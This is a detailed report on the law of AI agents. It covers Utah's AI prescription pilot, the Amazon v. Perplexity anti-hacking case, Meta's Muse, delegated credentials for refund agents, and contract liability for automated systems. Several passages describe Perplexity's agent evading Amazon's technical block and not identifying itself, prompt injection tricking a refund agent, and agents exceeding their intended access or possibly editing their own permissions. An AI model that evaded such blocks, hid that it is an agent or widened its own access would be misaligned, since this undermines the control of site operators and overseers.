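The acne pilot goes further than renewals because the AI can issue a first prescription, though a doctor must still review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). Mello had warned in the spring about this kind of growth, where approving one modest use quickly leads to a much larger role for AI. The state has also asked the medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals. However, a first prescription with a doctor's review may be safer than a renewal without one, so the review matters more than whether the prescription is new.

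### The FDA and other states

Doctronic's executives regard their AI as practising medicine, which states regulate. The FDA regulates medical devices, and its exemption for software that supports clinical decisions does not cover software that advises patients. An article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, quoted by the consumer group Public Citizen, concluded that the chatbot "should probably be considered a device". Public Citizen has urged Utah to suspend the programme.

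The FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked for the FDA's permission. The service therefore depends on both Utah and the FDA choosing not to act, and only Utah has promised this in writing. A new FDA commissioner could change the agency's position without new legislation from Congress.

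Arizona, Delaware and Texas also have sandboxes, and Wyoming waives rules for AI. Doctronic has held talks in Arizona and Wyoming, but as of November it was still only planning to expand beyond Utah. Illinois law bars AI from conducting therapy, while Utah lets companies test mental-health tools. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the bill would let AI developers seek waivers of federal rules for up to ten years.

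### A licence for the AI itself

A waiver expires, so a company that wants AI to prescribe permanently needs the law to change. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced in January 2025 after an earlier attempt in 2023, would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs under federal law. A state statute would have to authorize the system to prescribe the drug, and the FDA would have to approve, clear or authorize the system. Doctronic's pilot would not qualify on its agreement alone, because the agreement is a promise not to enforce a law rather than a statute authorizing AI to prescribe.

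ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Utah's slides for the medical board list a licence modelled on a physician's as one of four possible long-term systems. Under that licence, the FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce the rules afterwards. Another option is to keep AI under a doctor's supervision.

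Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues proposed a clinical licence for AI in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025. They argue that device regulation suits a product with one fixed purpose, whereas a general medical AI behaves more like a clinician, whose abilities a regulator would normally test before allowing limited practice under continuing oversight. Bressman has since criticized Utah's approach as "a flawed regulatory playbook" in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026). He does not oppose AI prescribing, but thinks it should have to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

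An exam alone would be a poor basis for such a licence. The chatbots in the Oxford trial identified conditions well from written cases, but ordinary people using them did not. A supervised period with real patients, like Utah's Phase 1, would reveal more. Updates are another problem, because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight after it passes the exam, which can't happen with a doctor. A regulator would have to license a particular version, or decide how much a system can change before it needs another test.

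Discipline would also be hard to apply to AI. Since an AI system has nothing to lose, penalties would have to fall on its developer, and a licence would probably have to require enough insurance to pay injured patients. Suspension would still stop a faulty system, more completely than it stops a bad doctor, who may move to another state to practise. But if a million patients got their refills from one system, suspending it would interrupt treatment for all of them on the same day, and a board might hesitate to suspend it over a few errors.

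## AI agents using a person's own accounts

Doctronic needed an agreement with Utah before its AI system could send prescription renewals to a pharmacy. An agent that orders groceries or answers email doesn't need an agreement with a state, because it works through accounts its user already has. The companies that run those accounts may not know an agent is using them, or they may know and object.

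### Three ways into an account

An agent can control a browser in which the user has already logged in to a site. At login, the site gives the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each request so that the user does not have to enter the password again. The agent's requests carry the same cookie, and they reach the site from the user's own computer under the user's name. Browsers also send a user-agent string, a line of text identifying the software, which a developer can use to disclose that an agent is in control. Otherwise, the site has only indirect clues, such as the speed of the clicks.

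An agent can hold the user's password and log in from another machine. The site receives the correct password from an unfamiliar computer, often one in a data centre, and may text the user a code to confirm the login. A password usually gives access to the whole account, so any narrower limit on the agent depends on its developer.

Some services can give an agent a token that works only for permissions the user has approved, such as reading email but not sending it. The user logs in at the service itself to approve them. This is delegation, which means giving an agent limited authority and recording it so that others can check it. The service can see which developer's software is acting, for whom and with what permissions, and it can cancel the token without locking the user out. It can also refuse to issue a token, so this method works only if the service cooperates.

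### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

The first major lawsuit over such agents concerned Comet, a logged-in browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet runs on the user's computer much as Chrome does, and has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on request. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon says it then put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it within 24 hours. Perplexity also chose not to identify the Assistant in the user-agent string. Identifying it there would have let Amazon block it, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026).

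Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law that allows both prosecutions and private suits, and under a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues. She thought Amazon would probably prove that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's.

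The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's password-protected systems. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the order also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained that way. Perplexity asked that Amazon post a $1 billion bond, but PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* notes that Chesney found too little information to estimate the possible losses.

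The ban never took effect. Chesney delayed it for a week, and then the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, put it on hold during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). A three-judge panel vacated the ban on August 4. Amazon asked for a rehearing, and the court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

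### Who accesses the website

To win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization or beyond its authorization, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The appeal depended on whether Perplexity had "accessed" a computer within the meaning of the law.

The panel began with *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court took access to mean entering a computer system or a part of one. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this without authorization, and the panel read that word as referring to a person. The legal definition of a person includes companies, so "whoever" could cover Perplexity, but not the Assistant, which is a tool, however advanced. Amazon therefore had to show that Perplexity itself entered Amazon's computers, either directly or by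 using the Assistant.

For the direct route, the panel looked at which machines communicate with each other. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. The user's browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers with the user's instructions.
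3. Those servers send back directions for the next step on the page.
4. The Assistant carries out the directions in the browser, which contacts Amazon again.

By this description, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The panel took it largely from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with the browser maker Mozilla and others. The panel also rejected the argument that Perplexity accessed Amazon's servers indirectly. It reasoned that receiving screenshots and sending directions did not amount to entering the servers, so the user accessed them, with the Assistant's help.

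The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, customers who turned on the Assistant might be criminally liable for helping. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that California's definition of access may be broader, but the panel thought it still concerned the person who accesses the computer or causes the access.

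The weakest step in the argument is from "the Assistant is a tool" to "the Assistant is the user's tool". A customer may ask only for running shoes, while Perplexity's servers determine each click. At the June hearing, according to a report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung instead described the user as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in. A software trade association supporting a rehearing argued that the panel had ignored evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

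That objection is stronger under the California law, since Perplexity's directions clearly help cause what the browser does. The rule of lenity supports the result better than the route the data takes. It is hard to believe that Congress meant to make it a crime to let software do one's shopping.

### Claims that remain open

In the August decision, the panel predicted from the evidence so far that Amazon would probably lose on these two laws. The panel wrote that it did not "establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. In a footnote, it added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Wilson Sonsini lists other possible claims, including trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, here servers) and interference with Amazon's contracts.

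The panel also did not decide whether a customer's permission can override a website's refusal. That question concerns authorization, and the panel had already found that Perplexity probably did not access anything.

Contract law can stop a company that has won under the CFAA. The law firm Ropes & Gray cites the example of hiQ Labs, which collected data from public LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2022 that collecting public data did not violate the CFAA. Later that year, a district court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

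Amazon has since turned to contract law as well. Its amended complaint, filed September 21, also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). If Amazon can prove that the machines communicate differently from how the panel described, much of the panel's August reasoning would no longer apply.

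The contract claim is also difficult because, as IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* notes, Amazon's rules on agents are addressed to its users and not to outside companies. Amazon would have to show that Perplexity itself agreed to the rules, or argue that Perplexity led customers to break them.

### Agents on the developer's own servers

Chesney had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a service that brought people's social media accounts together, and Facebook users voluntarily gave it their login details. The court held that Power Ventures violated the CFAA by carrying on after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. According to a summary on Mondaq, the rule is that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even when users have shared their credentials.

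The August panel distinguished the 2016 Power Ventures case instead of overruling it. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, Power Ventures' own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. The court in 2016 had also mostly discussed authorization and assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's computers.

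| Product | Where it ran | Result under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| Power Ventures | The company's own systems | The company was liable |
| BrandTotal's browser extension | The user's computer, where it passively collected data Meta had already sent | A district court found no access by the extension |
| Comet's Assistant | The user's computer, with directions from Perplexity's servers | The user, and probably not Perplexity, accessed the site |
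| Muse | A computer in Meta's cloud | The August decision does not settle it |

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, on September 8. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes it as running on a dedicated virtual machine, a walled-off computer inside Meta's data centres. When Muse opens a shop's website, the request comes from Meta's equipment, just as Power Ventures' requests came from its own systems. The August ruling therefore protects Meta less than it protects Perplexity.

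Meta could reply that each user has a separate machine that carries out that user's instructions, so it is in effect the user's computer. There is some precedent in the *Cablevision* case, which Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, recalls in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). The court held that customers made the recordings on a video recorder that the cable company operated remotely, because they pressed the button. But that was a copyright case, and those customers chose particular programmes, whereas a Muse user may have given only a general goal.

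It seems odd for the ruling to depend so much on where the browser runs, when the same customer could be buying the same shoes through the same account. The ruling gives developers a reason to run agents on users' devices. That has a practical drawback, since an agent in the cloud can keep working after the user closes the app or turns off the phone.

### What Muse and Dots do by default

Zuckerberg said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The figure doesn't show how many let Muse send email or spend money. Most people pay nothing, and TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* lists the paid plans at $20 and $100 a month.

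Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes the default limits on Muse. Muse checks with the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase. Users choose which apps it can reach and whether it can only read email or also send it. A separate program, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Users can also see a log of Muse's past and planned actions. Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them, and it can pay at checkout with a single-use card number. These are Meta's own claims, and apart from the card number, the protections depend mostly on Meta's software rather than on the websites Muse visits.

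OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse, send email and buy things through the accounts a user connects. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched them in September for its more expensive plans and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on December 2. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) describe a Wallet feature, rolling out first to adult Pro subscribers in the United States, that hides the user's real card from the agent and the shop. OpenAI warns that some websites may not support purchases by agents, and that a user's approval does not confirm that an order went through.

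Amazon asked Meta to remove it from Muse, and when Meta declined, Amazon began blocking the agent on September 20. Users saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use. Constantin lists Amazon's objections, including that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta's assurance that Muse cannot see passwords doesn't really answer the second objection, because Meta also says that it stores them.

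Amazon evidently recognized Muse without the agent identifying itself, perhaps because traffic from Meta's data centres is easier to spot than traffic from a customer's laptop. Amazon's earlier barrier against Comet had lasted less than a day. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. Amazon's blocking may therefore affect ordinary shopping more than anything the Ninth Circuit decided.

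### The customer's choice and the website's control

Perplexity's case rests on a comparison with ordinary browsers. MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban* quotes its argument that when someone shops on Amazon in Safari, nobody thinks Apple has accessed Amazon. Perplexity also says Amazon's real worry is that shoppers will see fewer advertisements, which Amazon disputes, according to FindLaw. EFF adds that large companies too often use the CFAA against small developers of useful tools. The panel accepted part of this, saying the injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

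Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it says operate openly and respect a restaurant's or airline's decision not to participate. Muse is a go-between like those services, but a delivery app takes orders from its own customers, while an agent uses an account that Amazon gave the shopper.

The security argument is more persuasive in principle. An agent can mistake text planted on a web page for its user's instructions, and the damage is harder to contain if the website cannot distinguish agents from people. But the panel found Amazon's evidence of security risk limited, and thought that customers unhappy with the Assistant's choices would blame the Assistant. Amazon may have better evidence in a later case, now that millions of people have such agents.

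Most of the practical disagreement is about whether agents should identify themselves to websites. If they do, a website can slow down a faulty agent or ask the customer to confirm an unusual order, but it can also block every competitor's agent. Amazon had told Perplexity in advance that it would not allow Comet's agent, so Perplexity had a commercial reason not to identify it, even if doing so would have made shopping safer. Goldman thinks website operators need the power to fend off attacks but expects them to claim more power than they need.

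### When the user is the one who accessed

The August ruling means that, under these two anti-hacking laws at least, an agent working in its user's own browser can act on a website without authorization of its own. But treating the user as the person who accesses the website also makes the user the obvious person to hold to its rules. Amazon's conditions on agents apply to customers who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent". According to Amazon's message to Muse users, customers have agreed to those conditions even if they never read them.

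Amazon could sue such a customer for breach of contract, though closing the account would be cheaper and attract less attention. Goldman asks whether Amazon could also bring hacking claims against users. The panel's concern about criminal liability suggests that judges would resist such claims, and *Van Buren* makes a breach of website terms a weak basis for a CFAA claim, but the August decision did not rule them out. Who pays when an agent orders the wrong thing is a separate question of contract and payment law. If an employer issued the login, the employer's rules also apply.

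The same reasoning could apply to a tenant whose agent logs in to a court's filing site. If the agent works through the browser on the tenant's laptop, the tenant is probably the one who accessed the site. If the site's terms forbid automated filing, the tenant is also the one who has broken them, even if the developer chose not to reveal that an agent was doing the work.

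## AI agents with an organization's credentials

Amazon can block a shopper's agent because Amazon runs the website. When a company connects an agent to its own customer records or refund system, it issues the credential and writes the rules itself, so it doesn't need anyone else's permission. What the agent can reach then depends on how carefully the company sets up the access.

### One refund, check by check

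*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes authentication, authorization and auditability. Authentication confirms who or what is making a request. Authorization determines what the requester may do. Auditability lets others verify that nobody has altered the credentials and claims involved, and in practice it also requires a log of each action. Companies usually assign permissions to a role, such as "support staff", rather than to each person. Under the principle of least privilege, each role gets only the permissions its work requires.

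Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a $180 coffee grinder arrived broken, and an AI agent handles the message. The shop lets the agent refund up to $200 at a time and $5,000 a day. A well-designed refund system would take the request through these steps:

1. The agent presents a token. The system checks the issuer's digital signature and the expiry date, which establishes which agent is asking.
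2. The system looks up the agent's role. It includes refunds, but not changing a customer's bank details or deleting records.
3. The system finds the order and confirms that the customer paid $180 and has not already had the money back.
4. It compares the amount with both limits. A refund above $200 would go to a supervisor, but this one can proceed.
5. It returns the money to the card that paid, and logs the agent, the amount, the time and the permission it relied on.

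None of these steps confirms that the grinder is broken. A customer may still get the money by lying, or by hiding instructions in the message to trick the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. The limits only cap the shop's loss, which would be $5,000 if customers fooled the agent all day.

Even a daily limit takes some care to enforce. Suppose an agent with a $5,000 daily refund limit has already refunded $4,900 when two requests for $80 arrive at the same moment. Each fits within the remaining $100, so if the system checks both before recording either, the day's total reaches $5,060. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that sets the money aside before it issues a single-use credential for the payment. The first request would then reserve $80, and the second would fail.

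The shop could instead rely only on a written instruction to the agent, such as "never refund more than $200." South and colleagues consider plain language too ambiguous and easy to subvert to be the only control. They propose having an AI system translate such instructions into formal rules, which a person approves and ordinary software enforces. This works best for rules about resources, such as keeping the agent out of the payroll database. A rule about the task, such as refunding only damaged goods, is much harder to reduce to a list of permissions, so the shop still depends partly on the agent's judgment.

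### Borrowed access and recorded delegation

The quickest way to set up the refund agent is to run it under the login of an employee, say Priya. The shop could instead give the agent its own identity and record that Priya has delegated certain refunds to it.

| | The agent uses Priya's login | The agent has its own identity and a delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in the log | Priya refunded $180 | The refund agent, acting for Priya, refunded $180 |
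| Permissions | Everything Priya may do | Refunds within the delegated limits |
| Stopping the agent | Suspend Priya's account or change the password | Cancel the agent's token, while Priya keeps working |
| After a wrong refund | Priya has to show that the agent made it | The shop can ask who set the limits and who was supervising |

The borrowed login is unfair to Priya, who may have to answer for a refund she never saw. It also makes it harder for the shop to hold employees responsible, because one who refunds a friend's purchase can blame the agent. Security specialists want non-repudiation, a record good enough that people cannot credibly deny what they did or approved. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that agents running with a user's own access undermine non-repudiation.

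Shared accounts make tracing even harder. If five agents and two old scripts all log in as "support-system", the log may not show which of them paid the customer.

A delegation from Priya makes less sense for an agent that works through lost parcels overnight without a request from anyone. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the standards body OpenID Foundation, argues that agents acting on their own need their own credentials, permissions and audit trails. Some agents alternate between acting independently and acting for a user, so the log has to show which they were doing each time. The shop would also need to name a manager who answers for the agent, since no employee started the job.

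A good log gives the shop facts for deciding who is at fault, but it does not settle the question. Priya may have delegated refunds sensibly to an agent that a developer had configured badly, or a manager may have set the limit too high.

### Three proposals for delegated authority

Much of the technology for this already exists. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, provides limited tokens that a personal agent can use, and OpenID Connect adds an ID token with information about the user. Both suit narrow, predictable jobs, such as a calendar service reading a traveller's itinerary from an airline, but an agent may choose its own steps.

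South and colleagues therefore add two tokens to the user's. An agent-ID token describes the agent and can list its capabilities and limitations. A delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two tokens and states what the agent may do and when that authority ends. A service can then check who delegated the task, which agent is performing it and whether the request is within the limits the user set. The delegation token is a design and not an agreed standard, though it builds on widely used protocols.

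The OpenID Foundation's October 2025 paper mostly sets out work to be done. According to The Paypers' *OpenID Foundation warns of security flaws in AI agent identity*, it recommends established protocols such as OAuth, along with the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI systems to outside tools. The paper also identifies cases where current standards fall short. Identity Week's *OpenID Foundation whitepaper exposes critical AI agent security gaps* lists agents that work independently, operate across different companies or share permissions in complex ways. The refund agent mostly avoids these problems because it works inside one shop, but it would face them if it also negotiated with the courier's agent. In March 2026 the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that both people and agents expect finer control than organizations have so far put in place.

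In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed building example systems from commercial products and publishing a guide to them. It also asked how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to tie those actions back to a human's authorization. The project's first phase covers agents inside organizations and leaves out unknown agents from outside, such as the shopping agents that Amazon blocks.

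Progress has been slow compared with the spread of the agents. In a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) said the paper had drawn more than 600 formal responses and described the demonstration project as still planned. NIST has published a summary of the comments and two blog posts, but NCCoE is still inviting feedback on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and has not posted a finished guide there. In September, NIST (2026) finalized related guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse, which matter for agents because anyone who obtains an ordinary token can usually use it.

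Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, are working on the same problems. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes their recent meeting in San Francisco. One difficulty there was that an identifier may refer to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. If the refund agent starts a second agent to check the courier's tracking page, it is not obvious what the courier needs to know about either agent.

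Flanagan also worries about privacy. Identifiers that make an agent traceable could let different services piece together its user's activities, such as a job search or treatment for an illness. A service may need only proof that an agent has authority, not the name of the person who gave it. This objection is strongest for personal agents. An employer already knows who its employees are and has good reason to record what they delegate, though it need not give their names to every outside company.

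Vendors are acting before the standards are ready. Jadhav's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (2026) reports that Nvidia, for example, has added controls on agents' identity and authority to a safety platform. In August, an official, Doug Cossa, said that US agencies had no unified way to establish an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

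### What organizations do now

The most detailed figures come from Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, a survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit. Aembit, which sells access controls for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the sponsor stood to gain from alarming results. In January 2026 respondents described how an agent's identity usually appears when it acts:

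| Identity | Share of organizations |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity, issued to a program | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| The agent's own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The answers add up to well over 100% because many organizations use several methods. They show that borrowing an identity is common, but they count organizations rather than agents, so they do not support the survey report's heading that most agents borrow one.

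In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 32% of organizations could tell AI agents' actions from people's "very clearly". The Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports the other 68% as unable to clearly tell them apart, though that group presumably includes some who can do it fairly well. Indeed, 69% agreed at least somewhat that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever started it.

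About three-quarters of respondents agreed that agents often get more access than they need, which would violate the principle of least privilege. Only 18% said an agent's access typically depends on its own permissions, while 23% said it depends on those of the person making the request. *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), from Okta, which also sells identity software, reports that fewer than half of more than 300 security executives were confident they knew where their agents were and what those agents could do.

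The number of organizations that let agents change things is less clear. In Baron's survey, 56% had agents that interact with internal applications and 35% had agents in the pipelines that build and release software, but an agent that interacts with a system may only read from it. For sensitive or high-impact actions, 53% required human approval or review, and 59% used policies to restrict what the agent could do.

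Individual developers set firmer limits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Of the survey respondents, 56.1% said they would never give an agent root access, which is full control of a computer, and 61.7% said they would never give it sensitive data. These are stated intentions, and time pressure, among other things, affected how closely people checked.

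### Approval without attention

An agent that asks permission every few minutes teaches its user to click "allow" without looking, which South and colleagues call prompt fatigue.

Rules written in advance do not necessarily block more overreach. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an AI model to review them, and some wrote their own policies beforehand. The self-written policies blocked the least overreach, and people had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions at the time. That result casts some doubt on South's proposal, which relies on users to check rules that an AI system drafts for them. An organization can have a specialist write one policy for everyone, but the experiment did not test this.

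A sensible compromise is for agents to ask permission only before actions that matter. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing where agents read logs and documentation freely and, by default, edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They must ask before submitting a computing job or writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. The limit on writing files exists partly because an agent that could edit its own configuration file might change its own permissions. Users can switch to an "autopilot" mode that removes the confirmations.

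### Why access can grow in minutes

A manager at the shop can raise the refund agent's limit from $200 to $2,000 in a morning, because the limit mainly protects the shop's own money, which the shop can risk as it likes. A licensing law protects patients and clients who had no part in choosing the rule, so changing it takes a legislature, which can be slow. Schweikert's bill to let AI prescribe drugs dates back to 2023.

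In VentureBeat's *AI agents need more than access control* (2026), an article that Cisco sponsored, Matt Caulfield of Cisco says, "We hire people over weeks or months. We hire agents in minutes." An employee can extend an agent's reach almost as quickly, with or without permission, by pasting in a password or an access key. Proper authentication takes longer to arrange. In Baron's survey, half of respondents said that setting up and maintaining it for a typical agent took at least a day of engineering work, and 7% said more than ten days. That difference probably explains many of the borrowed logins.

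Agents have already exceeded their intended access, sometimes causing serious damage. The organization usually has to answer to the people affected, because it chose to connect the agent or employed the person who did. If a shop's agent sends a customer's records to a stranger, the customer will complain to the shop, regardless of whose login the agent used. The shop can then discipline an employee or, if the contract allows it, try to recover the cost from the software's developer.

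Inside the organization, responsibility is much less settled. In Baron's survey, 28% of respondents said security or IT teams were responsible for an agent's unintended action, 25% said developers, and 18% said business or product owners. Only 6% named the user who had started the task, and 15% were unsure. When an agent uses that user's login, the records therefore identify the person organizations are least likely to hold responsible.

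An organization can delegate only the authority it has, so a doctor's login does not make a clinic's agent a licensed prescriber. The login can also hide the agent's limitations from other systems. In a hypothetical example from South and colleagues, an agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials, which give it access to every record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it suggests a diagnosis without using the video. The doctor overlooks the agent's standard caveat that it did not use all the information. A token listing the agent's limitations could have prompted the portal to send the video to a person.

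## Payments, contracts and electronic signatures made by AI

A shop that lets an AI agent pay refunds risks only its own money. If the agent orders stock, the supplier needs to know that the shop will have to pay. For ordinary purchases, the law settled this before AI agents existed, and the order generally binds whoever uses the software.

### Why software can bind its user

People made contracts through other machines before they made them through computers. In December 1970, England's Court of Appeal decided a case about a car park where a machine gave each driver a ticket. Lord Denning reasoned that the owner made an offer by presenting the machine as ready for customers, and that a driver accepted it by pulling up at the entrance, so no employee had to know the driver was there.

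American law applies the same principle to software through the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts or responds to a transaction without a person's review. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew about it or read the terms. Under the official comments, the intention that a contract normally requires comes from how people program and use the machine. If a manufacturer's computer orders parts whenever stock runs low, the manufacturer has made and signed the order.

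The word "agent" in "electronic agent" is misleading, because the Act's comments treat an electronic agent as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. When a human agent exceeds their authority, by contrast, the person they represent can sometimes reject the deal. The drafters foresaw AI that could "learn through experience" and thought courts might interpret the definition of "electronic agent" to account for it, but they did not explain what should then change.

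Under the federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN), a contract is not invalid solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". A supplier may therefore have to show that an order came from the buyer's own software and not from a hacker.

### When the software makes a bad deal

The Uniform Act lets people undo some mistakes. Suppose a shopper types 10 instead of 1 at an automated checkout that offers no chance to correct the order. The shopper can cancel by telling the shop promptly, following its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not using them. The shop cannot remove this right by contract, though it can avoid the problem by adding a confirmation screen.

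The Act gives this right only for errors that an individual makes when dealing with someone else's machine. If the shopper's own AI agent mistakenly orders ten, the general law of mistake applies, which usually gives the buyer less help if the seller had no reason to notice the error.

In 2020, Singapore's highest court ruled on a dispute over automated trades. After a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, the trading firm B2C2's software sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and the court held that it had no right to do so. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, most of the judges considered what its programmer had known and expected, because the software had no knowledge of its own.

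The United Nations' trade-law commission adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024, which also covers systems whose output nobody can fully predict (UNCITRAL, 2025). The parties can agree on how to decide who an automated system's action belongs to. Otherwise, it belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. The accompanying guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, controlled its settings and benefited. This usually points to the customer rather than the developer, although the customer may have a separate claim against the developer.

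An optional article softens this rule. The other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. A seller would have trouble enforcing an order for 4,000 toasters from a household's shopping agent, but an order for the wrong toaster would probably stand because nothing about it would alert the seller. The model law has no force until a country enacts it. A new Commonwealth model law is meant to make enactment easier, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

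### Air Canada's chatbot

A company can also be liable for what its software tells people, even when the software makes no contract. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but it linked to a page that said they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied for the discount, and was refused.

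In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

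This well-known decision is narrow. Rivers found that Air Canada had been careless about the accuracy of its information, but did not hold that the chatbot had changed the contract. The airline also relied on its contract terms without producing them, so a company that did produce its terms might have a stronger defence. Even so, the ruling makes it hard for a company to deny responsibility for a chatbot's answer just because no employee wrote it.

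### Acts that still need a person

The electronic-agent laws allow deals to be made without human review, but they do not replace rules that require a particular person to act. For example, both American statutes exclude wills. Some states now accept electronic wills, but the person making the will must still sign it, usually with witnesses.

Notarization still requires a person, even as the technology changes. The Uniform Act lets a notary sign electronically, and its comments describe the notary and the signer in the same room. Most states have since allowed notaries to meet signers by video, but a notary still has to verify each signer's identity. Sworn statements also require a person to swear to them, so an AI system can write an affidavit but cannot take the oath.

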